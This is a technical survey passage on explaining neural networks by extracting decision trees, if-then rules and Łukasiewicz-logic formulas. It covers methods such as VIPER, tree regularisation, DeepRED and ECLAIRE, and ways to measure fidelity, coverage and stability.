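Training reduces the mismatch (cross-entropy) between each leaf's class probabilities and the target probabilities, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf. The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this description is a better guide. Frosst and Hinton also penalise nodes that send most of the data one way, because training otherwise tended to get stuck with such nodes. The penalty halves with each level down the tree, since uneven splits are more often appropriate at lower levels.

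| Data set | Network | Distilled tree | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Letter | 95.9% (several networks) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Connect4 positions | – | 80.60% | 78.63% |

On MNIST, the distilled tree's accuracy was about halfway between the network's and that of the tree trained directly. It was trained on a mix of the network's probabilities and the true labels, so it is not a pure imitation of the network. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the distilled tree agreed with the network, but the accuracies of the two imply that they agreed on between 96.0 and 97.6 per cent of test images.

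Better training methods have since achieved similar or larger gains without a network to imitate. Trees that Panda and colleagues trained directly nearly matched the distilled tree on MNIST and beat it by about eight percentage points on Letter. Part of the benefit Frosst and Hinton found may therefore reflect how hard oblique trees were to train at the time.

The MNIST tree has eight levels, so one explanation consists of eight tests with 784 weights each. Drawing the weights as pictures makes the tests easier to understand. In a smaller tree, one test separates 3 from 8 by the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the first test separates games played around the edges of the board from those played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton use only the prediction of the most probable leaf. Averaging the predictions of all the leaves would be marginally more accurate,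 but the explanation would then involve every test in the tree.

### Choosing states for control policies

A controller's actions determine which states it reaches next. If a tree learns only from states that the network visits, one mistake can lead it to states unlike any in its training data. DAGGER, an older imitation method, therefore lets the current tree control the system, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, adds them to the data and fits a new tree.

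Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improve on this with VIPER, which concentrates on states where a mistake would be costly. It fits each new tree to a sample in which a state s appears in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the future reward expected if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the future reward expected if the controller first takes action a. The difference is how much expected reward the worst possible action would lose. In Pong, this loss should be large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when the ball is moving away.

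Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why plain agreement with the network is a poor target. The corridor has a large reward down a turning on the left and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turning but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

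On the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER matched the network's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but finds that they don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

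*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rightly objects that people can't work through such deep trees by hand, but Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly for verification. For five Pong states, they calculated how far the state could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verification tool for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states with a comparable network, and produced no answer for the fifth within an hour. Unlike a proof about the exact trees of Chang and colleagues, a proof about a VIPER tree doesn't carry over to the network, so the tree has to replace the network.

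### Training the network to suit a small tree

Networks with similar accuracy can differ in how well a small tree imitates them. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore train the network to be easy to imitate, a method they call tree regularisation. It minimises

prediction error + λ · Ω(W)

where W stands for the network's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω(W) measures how complicated a tree the network needs. To calculate Ω(W), the method runs the network on a reference set, fits an axis-aligned tree to its yes-or-no predictions, prunes the tree, and averages the number of tests that each input passes through.

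For example, suppose a tree first tests whether x1 > 0.875, returns "low" if so, and otherwise applies one more test. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, an eighth of them need one test and the rest need two, so the average path length is 1.875. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of nodes because a tree can have a few long paths for unusual cases and still have a low average if most inputs need only a few tests.

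Gradient descent can't use Ω(W) directly, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally changes its shape abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network that takes all the weights of the first as input and predicts the path length. Its output changes smoothly, so gradient descent can use it to adjust the first network's weights and reduce the path length. The second network learns from 50 or 100 examples, each pairing a set of weights with the true path length. Some examples come from recent stages of training, others from random weights or fresh starts. As the first network changes, the second must be retrained on newer examples.

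The main tests used gated recurrent networks on medical records and speech recordings. No finite tree can reproduce these networks exactly, because their gates are smooth. The table shows the gain in AUC over ordinary weight penalties at the same path length, and how often the network and its tree made the same prediction.

| Task | Data | Average path length | Gain in AUC | Agreement with tree |
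|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes and treatments | 11,786 patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| HIV: low count of CD4 immune cells | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV: not taking drugs as prescribed | the same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| Stop consonants in speech | 6,303 sentences | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

Tree regularisation also usually did better than decision trees trained directly on the data. It added little training time, because the second network needed retraining only once every 25 passes through the data. On speech data, tree regularisation raised the average time per pass from 2,116 to 2,191 seconds.

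A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible, since its tests measured breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was more puzzling because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. Wu and colleagues treat this as a useful clue about variables missing from the data. But this tree had the lowest agreement with its network, 81 per cent, so the odd predictions may come from the tree rather than the network.

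One tree for all patients may also be too restrictive. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) fit a separate tree for each of several groups that experts define in advance, such as mildly ill and severely ill patients. They call these groups regions, but the groups are not defined by activation patterns.

Penalising the sum of the groups' path lengths made simple groups trivial and left difficult ones complicated. Penalising only the most complicated group avoided this, but two groups could alternate as the most complicated, and training took nine times as long. The final version penalises a few of the most complicated groups. On an artificial task with 250 noisy training points, it classified 93.1 per cent of test points correctly with an average path length of 8.2. Accuracy was 84.5 per cent with a single-tree penalty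 and 83.0 per cent with no penalty, with average path lengths of 6.3 and 17.9 respectively.

The 2019 paper also reports that the original method often gave different results from different starting weights. This was partly because the software randomly chose which features to consider for each test, so the same network could have different path lengths. Keeping the random choices fixed, pruning more consistently and adding artificial examples for the second network made training more reliable. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) presents the single-tree and group versions together.

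### Trees for parts of a network

A small tree that tests individual pixels rarely imitates an image network well. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) instead keep the layers that turn pixels into features and use a tree in place of those that turn features into classes. They fit the tree with TAO and a penalty that sets most of the weights in its tests to zero.

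They applied this to VGG16, an image network, on 16 ImageNet classes. The network misclassified 6.79 per cent of test images. A tree with 39 nodes misclassified 7.90 per cent and used 1,366 of the 8,192 features. A tree with 31 nodes, just enough for one leaf per class, misclassified 9.56 per cent and used 408 features. The larger tree classified every training image correctly, while the network misclassified 0.2 per cent of them. Hada and colleagues therefore seem to have fitted the tree to the true labels, not to the network's answers.

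Hada and colleagues also tested whether the tree's weights matter in the network. Each node of the tree checks whether a weighted sum of features is at least zero. The features come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative. Setting every feature with a positive weight to zero therefore sends all images down the left branch, as long as a feature with a negative weight remains above zero. By combining such changes along a path, they sent every image to one chosen leaf. When they made the same changes inside the network, it assigned nearly all images to that leaf's class. Each change depended on only about 200 features.

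The smaller tree grouped classes by their usual surroundings. Speedboats, killer whales and bald eagles shared a branch, while goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training images, were on a separate branch from the sea animals. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may misclassify an object against an unusual background. The tree can't show how the network recognises water or sky, because its inputs are features the network has already computed.

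*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits trees to single neurons in a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found neurons that behave like rules, such as one that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons with trees of depth four. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether a square is empty or whether the last move flipped its piece.

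In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees' outputs, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons made its predictions much worse.

A more specific test switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a diagonal line. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern, and in 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore help the model predict moves that the patterns in their trees make legal, but other parts of the model must also support these moves, since most kept more than a tenth of their probability. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its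 world model* offers mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out readable rules, after disproving one theory of how the model tracks flipped pieces.

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, which would make it hard to describe with one small tree. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore replaced the feed-forward blocks of a 6 × 6 Othello model with transcoders. Each transcoder imitates a block by means of 8,192 features, only about 25 of which are active at a time. Zhang then fitted trees to the features and scored them by F1, which reaches 1 only if a tree identifies every case where the feature is active and produces no false positives. The trees scored above 0.99 for 58.1 per cent of features in layer 0, but for only 1.8 per cent in layer 5.

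This decline may still fit with the finding by Singh and colleagues that the most rule-like neurons are in layers 5 and 6. Their model has eight layers, and they left out the last because simple rules don't describe it well. Layer 5 of Zhang's smaller model may play a similar role to that last layer. Larger trees might not help much, because Zhang found that random forests rarely explained features that single trees could not. The trees failed on 13 to 20 per cent of features because the hand-written facts about the board didn't include the right concepts.

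### Signs that a small tree is failing

High agreement can hide failures on rare inputs. The worked network classifies every input with x1 below 0.75 as high. If 99 per cent of a data set's records are in that range, a tree with no tests that always outputs "high" agrees with the network on at least 99 per cent of the records, but it disagrees with the network whenever x1 is above 0.875.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar failure in a simplified version of Pong. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games, but they used a solver to show that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The network didn't make this mistake. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, then used the solver to prove that it never loses. If a proof isn't possible, generating more inputs in rare but important parts of the input space can reveal such failures.

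Another warning sign is that different samples produce different trees. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record. A tree that tests x1 ≥ 0.875 and one that tests x2 ≥ 0.875 then both agree with the worked network on every record, and the algorithm picks between them by chance. Over the whole square, the first agrees with the network on 98.4 per cent of inputs and the second on only 78.1 per cent. TREPAN could tell them apart, because it draws each feature separately and so generates inputs where x1 and x2 differ. But drawing features separately can also waste tests on combinations that never occur.

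A simple check is to refit the tree several times and compare the results. When Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on artificial data with a strong tree penalty, seven produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the other three were similar. If the trees differ but agree with the network equally well, a user shouldn't draw strong conclusions from which features any one tree tests.

A third sign is the tree's size. If the tree keeps growing as its agreement with the network improves, that is a sign that the network's behaviour has no short description in terms of the features the tree tests. VIPER needed 3 nodes to balance a pole on a cart, 31 for simplified Pong and 769 for Atari Pong. For a simulated running robot it needed 9,757, and the tree still earned 4 per cent less reward than the network. Tree regularisation can also require large trees. To predict mechanical ventilation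 with an AUC of 0.88, the recurrent network needed a tree with an average path length of 60. Combining the network with a simpler model that sorts time steps into clusters reduced this to 28, but each prediction then also depends on the clusters.

### Using the tree instead of the network

A small tree that imitates a network well could replace it. Frosst and Hinton use trees this way, as do Bastani and colleagues. The tree then needs only to perform well, and agreement with the network no longer matters in itself. The network serves as a training aid, and TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 suggests that it can be a useful one. In the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues, a single clinician who compared two trees also preferred the one from a regularised network to the one trained directly on the same group of patients, because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus.

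Wu and colleagues defend keeping the network and consider perfect agreement with the tree undesirable, because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult cases. Their trees for groups of patients and other data agreed with the networks on about 89 per cent of examples. But the network can be more accurate than the tree only on the other 11 per cent, where the tree can't explain the network's answers. At very strong penalties, the networks performed no better than trees trained directly for each group, so there is little reason to keep the networks in that case.

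Craven and Shavlik's voting data have two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The reported figures imply that only the network was right on about 2.8 per cent of test examples, and only the tree on about 1.4 per cent. Anyone who keeps both models can compare their answers and send the disagreements to a person, knowing that the network is right in about two-thirds of them.

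The objection is weaker when an auditor has to explain a network that a bank or hospital already uses. It is also weaker for trees that describe single neurons, since they can't replace a whole model. In both cases the tree's agreement with the network is essential, and the auditor should treat any input on which they disagree as unexplained.

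## Extracting rules and logical formulas from ReLU networks

Unlike a decision tree, a set of if-then rules doesn't always give exactly one answer. Two rules can apply to the same input, and some inputs may satisfy no rule. But a person can check each rule without reading the others, and a rule can leave out conditions that a tree needs only to separate its branches.

Overlapping rules are a problem only if they disagree. At (0.9, 0.4), for example, "If x1 ≥ 0.875, then low" conflicts with "If x2 ≤ 0.5, then high". One way to settle such conflicts is to put the rules in a fixed order and use the first that applies, but each rule then holds only for inputs that no earlier rule matches. Another is to take a vote among all the rules that apply. Inputs that match no rule get a default class.

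### Rules for the worked network

The class is low if the score is at most 0.5, which happens when ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is at least 0.75. The sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. The class is therefore low exactly when z1, z2 or z1 + z2 is at least 0.75, which gives three rules:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75, then low.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75, then low.
- If x1 ≥ 0.875, then low.

These rules, with "high" as the default, give the network's class everywhere in the square, while the exact tree built neuron by neuron needed 10 leaves. The first and third rules overlap at (0.9, 0.1), but both give the same class there.

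Many extraction programs allow only single-feature thresholds. Three rules of that kind are:

- If x1 ≥ 0.875, then low.
- If x1 ≥ 0.8125 and x2 ≤ 0.0625, then low.
- If x1 ≥ 0.8125 and x2 ≥ 0.9375, then low.

These rules are always correct when they apply, but they miss 1/128 of the square. For example, the input (0.8, 0.02) satisfies none of them and gets the default "high", although the network's class is low. Adding rules closes the gap slowly. A set of 31 rules, with 15 for each of the two small triangles, still misses 1/1024 of the square. The single-feature rules also don't show that the difference between x1 and x2 decides the class near the bottom edge. The number 0.0625 is only a convenient place to cut a corner off a triangle.

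### Looking inside the network or only querying it

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 survey classified extraction methods by how much of a network's inner structure they use. Decompositional methods examine individual neurons, pedagogical methods only query the network, and eclectic methods combine the two. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) sorts earlier algorithms this way. KT, which searches for combinations of inputs that switch a neuron on, is decompositional. The sampling method TREPAN is pedagogical. MofN, which looks for connections with similar weights, is eclectic.

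Converting a network exactly into a tree is also decompositional, but not every decompositional method is exact. DeepRED and its successor ECLAIRE fit trees to the outputs that hidden neurons produce on training data. They never use the weights directly, so each fit can introduce errors.

### DeepRED and the growth of rules

DeepRED extends CRED, an algorithm by Sato and Tsukimoto for networks with one hidden layer. For each class, it works backwards from the output:

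1. Run the training data through the network and record every neuron's output.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer's outputs, and turn its leaves into rules such as "If h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
3. For each condition in these rules, such as h2 > 0.5, fit a tree that predicts from the previous layer's outputs whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat step 3 until all the conditions are about input features.
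5. Substitute the rules into one another, one layer at a time. After each substitution, delete rules whose conditions contradict one another and conditions that others make redundant.

The number of rules can explode in step 5. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and four rules can make each condition true. Replacing each condition with one of its four rules can be done in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, and each way produces a separate rule. If each replacement rule also has three conditions, the 64 rules have up to nine conditions each. Substituting through one more layer of the same kind then gives up to 64 × 4⁹, or almost 17 million, rules.

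Zilke and colleagues limit this growth by capping each tree at ten levels and by not splitting groups that are small or already dominated by one class. They can also remove input features that the network barely needs. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz instead retrain the network to make rules easier to extract.

Extracting rules layer by layer can also complicate a simple boundary. In the example network, most of the boundary between the classes is the line x1 = 0.875, which a tree fitted to the inputs represents with one test. In terms of the first layer's outputs, the boundary is the slanted line ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) = 0.75, which single-neuron thresholds can only approximate with a staircase. Each threshold on ReLU(z1) is in turn a slanted line in x1 and x2, so approximating it with thresholds on single inputs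 requires another staircase.

The hidden layers help when they separate the classes more simply than the features do. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand to compute the parity of eight yes-or-no inputs (whether an odd number of them are "yes"). An ordinary tree learner needs all 256 combinations of inputs to learn parity, because no group of fewer than eight inputs gives any information about the answer. DeepRED extracted the rules from only 150 examples.

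### ECLAIRE

ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids the combinations by replacing a whole rule at once:

1. For each hidden layer, fit rules that predict the network's class from that layer's outputs.
2. For each of these rules, mark the training inputs that satisfy all its conditions together.
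3. Fit a second set of rules that predicts those marks directly from the input features, and keep the ones that predict "satisfied".
4. Give each of these the class of the rule it replaces, and pool the results from all layers.
5. Classify new inputs by majority vote, with a default class if no rule applies.

If four input rules describe when a hidden-layer rule applies, ECLAIRE replaces that rule with four rules, however many conditions it had. ECLAIRE also describes each hidden layer's rules directly in terms of the inputs, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. DeepRED's run time is exponential in the worst case, while ECLAIRE's, with the tree learner C5.0, grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training inputs and m the size of the widest layer.

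Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on networks with two to five hidden layers. The table lists agreement with the network, number of rules and run time, each averaged over five splits of the data. The "query only" column shows results for C5.0 rules fitted to the network's predictions. DeepRED also used C5.0.

| Task | Query only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
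| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| MAGIC particle data | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| MiniBooNE particle data | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
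| Letter | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED. DeepRED produced fewer rules only on MiniBooNE, where the researchers had to stop its trees from splitting small groups of samples for it to finish within the six-hour limit. REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, agreed with the networks about as often as DeepRED did. DeepRED's rule sets also varied far more in size, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 rules on XOR, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the multiplication of rules, which magnifies small differences between trees.

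The evidence that looking inside the network helps is weaker. On the four real two-class tasks, ECLAIRE agreed with the network between 0.1 and 2 percentage points more often than the query-only rules, but it needed 2 to 10 times as many rules. On Letter it did worse until the researchers also let it treat the input features as a hidden layer. This raised agreement to 64.7 per cent, which is still low for a network that is 95 per cent accurate.

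The large gain came on XOR, a task chosen because it is hard for tree learners. An input's class depends on whether exactly one of its first two features is above 0.5, and the other eight features are irrelevant. Neither of the first two features is informative alone, so C5.0 found no useful test and gave every input the same class.

In the tissue-type data, 91.3 per cent of tumours belong to one class. ECLAIRE's rules classified 88.9 per cent of tumours correctly, so always predicting the majority class would have been more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prefer the AUC for such data, and ECLAIRE's AUC was higher than that of the query-only rules (0.774 versus 0.725). They report the best of several settings for each method, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

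ECLAIRE's rule sets still grow with the size of the training data and the network. Using half the training data roughly halved the run time and the number of rules, and lowered agreement by at most half a percentage point. Dropping the least reliable quarter of the hidden-layer rules had a similar effect.

### Tracing one input at a time

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) builds a tree from the paths of individual inputs. The method runs the network on an input, then works backwards from the output. It keeps a connection only if the connection's signal, a neuron's output times a weight, is "sufficiently relevant" to the receiving neuron. Each remaining neuron becomes a step in a decision path, labelled with the input values that feed it. In deeper networks, a step can contain a path of its own. The method then merges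 the paths for all the chosen inputs into one tree.

Dropping weak connections can remove a neuron that decides the class, despite the word "equivalent" in the title. At (0.88, 0.14), the worked network's first layer outputs 0.74 and 0.02. The second neuron supplies less than 3 per cent of the layer's total output, but removing it would raise the score from 0.48 to 0.52 and change the class from low to high. The path would still end at "low", because the method records the network's actual answer, but the path could omit a neuron that the answer depends on.

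Seidel and Borghoff wrote a Java prototype that reads trained networks, including ones with convolutional and max-pooling layers. They conclude that it proves the derivation can work efficiently, but they give no figures for tree size, run time or how well the trees agree with their networks on any data set.

### Łukasiewicz logic

Logic can also describe a network exactly. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* treats each neuron's on-off condition as a true-or-false statement, so each region corresponds to a combination of these statements. In the worked network, "if z3 is on, then z1 or z2 is on" is always true. But these statements only identify the region, and a separate formula is still needed to compute the score.

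In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, so a formula's truth value can be the score itself. The logic has three basic operations:

- not: ¬x = 1 − x
- or: x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- and: x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". Between 0 and 1 they behave more like arithmetic. For example, 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 = 0.6, so "x or x" can have a different truth value from x. The operation ⊙ is already a ReLU neuron, because max(0, x + y − 1) = ReLU(x + y − 1).

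In the worked network, ReLU(z1) is therefore x1 ⊙ ¬x2, and ReLU(z2) is x1 ⊙ x2. Their sum never exceeds 1 in the unit square, so it equals

s = (x1 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ (x1 ⊙ x2)

The score is 1 − 2·ReLU(s − 0.5), which equals 1 − ReLU(2s − 1), or ¬(s ⊙ s). At (0.9, 0.4), s = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and s ⊙ s = 0.6, so the score is 0.4, as before.

In ordinary logic, "x1 and not x2, or x1 and x2" simplifies to x1, and the whole formula becomes "not x1". This matches the network at the four corners of the square, where the score is 1 − x1, but fails inside it. At (0.5, 0.5), s is 0 and the score is 1, whereas 1 − x1 is 0.5. Someone who reads the formula as ordinary logic would misunderstand the network.

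Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds such formulas. It first replaces each ReLU with one or more clipped ReLUs, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which keep every neuron's output between 0 and 1. It then reduces the weights inside each σ one unit at a time. If x has a weight of at least 1 in the expression f, the algorithm uses the identity

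σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1)

For a negative weight, the method first rewrites σ(f) as ¬σ(1 − f). Finally, it substitutes the neurons' formulas into one another. For example, applying the identity to σ(2s − 1) gives (σ(s − 1) ⊕ s) ⊙ σ(s). Since σ(s − 1) is always 0 and σ(s) is s, this simplifies to s ⊙ s.

Each use of the identity creates two smaller expressions, so formulas can become very long. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, over a million for m = 20. Fractional weights need an extra operation that multiplies a truth value by a constant. Every feature with a non-zero weight then takes at least one step, so a neuron with 20 features can also have a formula this long, even if its weights are small.

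A deep network's layers can keep the formula shorter. One fold of the sawtooth is (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which contains x four times, so substituting this formula into itself for each further fold multiplies the length by four. If a network with one hidden layer computes the same sawtooth, the formula's length roughly squares with each fold.

Zhang and Bölcskei also built networks from random formulas and then extracted formulas from those networks. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. This was a favourable test, since the layers of each network followed the structure of the formula it came from. The experiments don't include networks trained on data, which may have no short formula to recover.

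### Relating all networks that compute the same function

Two ReLU networks can have different weights, and even different numbers of layers, but compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't change the function, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Other rearrangements that preserve the function span several layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that a fixed list of logical axioms accounts for all the ways in which two networks can compute the same function.

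They first turn each network into a substitution graph, which has the layers of the network with clipped ReLUs and a short formula at each neuron. This avoids the long formulas that come from substituting everything. The graph for ten folds of the sawtooth needs only 30 short formulas, while x appears about a million times in the full formula. The graph also preserves the repeated folding that an exact tree hides, and the original network can be rebuilt from it.

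The axioms are equations that hold for all truth values, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x and x ⊙ ¬x = 0. A less obvious one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

Both sides equal the larger of x and y, but they correspond to different networks. Chang proved that if two formulas have the same truth value for every input, the axioms can turn one into the other in a finite number of steps. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. Some intermediate formulas may not correspond to any network, but the first and last always do.

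The axioms can also simplify a network. In one example by Zhang and Bölcskei, a branch computes (¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y). Reordering it gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is 0, so deleting the branch leaves the function unchanged. A nonzero output would require both y − x and x − y to be positive, the same kind of contradiction that makes a path in a tree infeasible.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

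- Every hidden neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, has a non-zero outgoing weight, and differs from the other neurons in its layer.
- The inputs and the score lie between 0 and 1.
- The weights and biases are whole numbers. Fractions need extra axioms for division, and arbitrary real numbers need axioms for multiplying by a constant.

For real weights, the domain can be any bounded box, because rescaling turns the box into the unit cube and the score into a number between 0 and 1. The worked network meets the conditions with the axioms for real numbers. It also meets them with the basic axioms if we rewrite 2·ReLU(s − 0.5) as ReLU(2s − 1), which makes all its weights and biases whole numbers.

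A version for finite grids adds axioms that hold only at the grid points. On the corners of the unit square, the extra axiom is x ⊕ x = x, which restores ordinary logic and lets the worked network's formula be simplified to ¬x1. Finer grids correspond to numbers stored with a fixed number of bits, so the same approach can describe networks that differ in theory but give the same outputs on a particular device.

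Chang's theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly. Stargalla and colleagues proved that even checking whether a network's output is zero everywhere is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution.

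## Measuring fidelity, coverage and comprehensibility

An exact tree or formula matches its network by construction, but anyone who uses a surrogate, a pruned tree or a set of approximate rules has to measure the match. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model agrees with the network, and coverage is the share to which the extracted model applies. Comprehensibility, or how well people can follow and use the model, is harder to measure. Model size is a rough measure, and experiments with people are a better one.

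### Fidelity and accuracy

Let f(x) be the network's class for an input x, and T(x) the extracted model's class. On n test inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs where T(x) = f(x)) / n

Accuracy compares T(x) with the true label instead of f(x), so a tree can be accurate without matching the network. Suppose the true label in the worked example is "low" exactly when x1 ≥ 0.875. The tree with that single test is then right everywhere, but the network is wrong in the two small triangles, so the tree has an accuracy of 100 per cent and a fidelity of 98.4 per cent.

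A tree's accuracy and its fidelity to the network limit each other. If the network's accuracy is a and the tree's fidelity is F, the tree's accuracy lies between a + F − 1 and 1 − |a − F|. For example, a tree with 95 per cent fidelity to a network that is 90 per cent accurate must be between 85 and 95 per cent accurate. Solving the same inequalities for F gives the possible range of agreement between Frosst and Hinton's distilled MNIST tree and its network.

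### Per-class fidelity

The table shows how the one-test tree's classes compare with the network's if inputs are spread evenly over the unit square.

| | Tree: low | Tree: high |
|---|---|---|
| Network: low | 8/64 | 1/64 |
| Network: high | 0 | 55/64 |

A model that always answers "high" agrees with the network on 55/64 of the square, or 85.9 per cent, so the tree's 98.4 per cent means little without this baseline.

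Per-class fidelity treats the network's class as the truth. The tree predicts "low" for 8/9 of the area that the network classifies as "low", so its recall for that class is 88.9 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "low" predictions that match the network, is 100 per cent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.941 for "low" and 0.991 for "high".

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) reports fidelity as F1 instead of plain agreement. The worked tree's two F1 scores average 0.966, while its plain agreement is 0.984, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

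With more classes, the table has one row and one column for each class. Hada and colleagues published such a table for VGG16 and the tree that replaces its last layers. Nearly all images fell on the diagonal, where the two agree.

### Scores and partial rules

If the network predicts a number, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of (f(x) − T(x))²) / (sum of (f(x) − mean of f)²)

R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always predicts the network's average output. If the one-test tree returns the network's average score on each side of the threshold (0.94 below 0.875 and 0.24 above it), its R² is 0.74. The tree gives almost every input the same class as the network but fails to explain about a quarter of the variance in the score. Its root mean square error is 0.14, but the error reaches 0.69 just to the left of (0.875, 0), where the network's score is 0.25. A user who cares about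 individual cases therefore needs the largest error as well as the root mean square error.

For rules or a tree with missing branches, coverage is the fraction of the n test inputs that match a rule or path. Fidelity depends on how the evaluator counts the remaining inputs. The rule "If x1 ≥ 0.875, then low" covers 12.5 per cent of the square and agrees with the network on all of it. Adding "high" as a default raises coverage to 100 per cent and lowers fidelity to 98.4 per cent. Without the default, fidelity is 12.5 per cent if uncovered inputs count as disagreements. The evaluator faces the same choice when data-guided pruning leaves gaps in a tree.

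### Stability across repeated extractions

Refitting a surrogate on different samples shows how much it depends on which sample was drawn. A surrogate tree's stability is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as another refitted tree, averaged over all the other refitted trees.

Jacobs and colleagues build this check into Trustee, their tool for extracting trees from any model that answers queries. With the suggested settings, Trustee works as follows:

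1. Draw 30 per cent of the data and fit a tree to the model's answers.
2. Add the inputs that the tree gets wrong to the data, with the model's answers, and repeat 50 times.
3. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity, and prune it to the 10 branches that classify the most inputs.
4. Do all of this 10 times and return the tree with the highest average agreement with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether step 4 was necessary by running Trustee 50 times without it on one task. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80 per cent of inputs.

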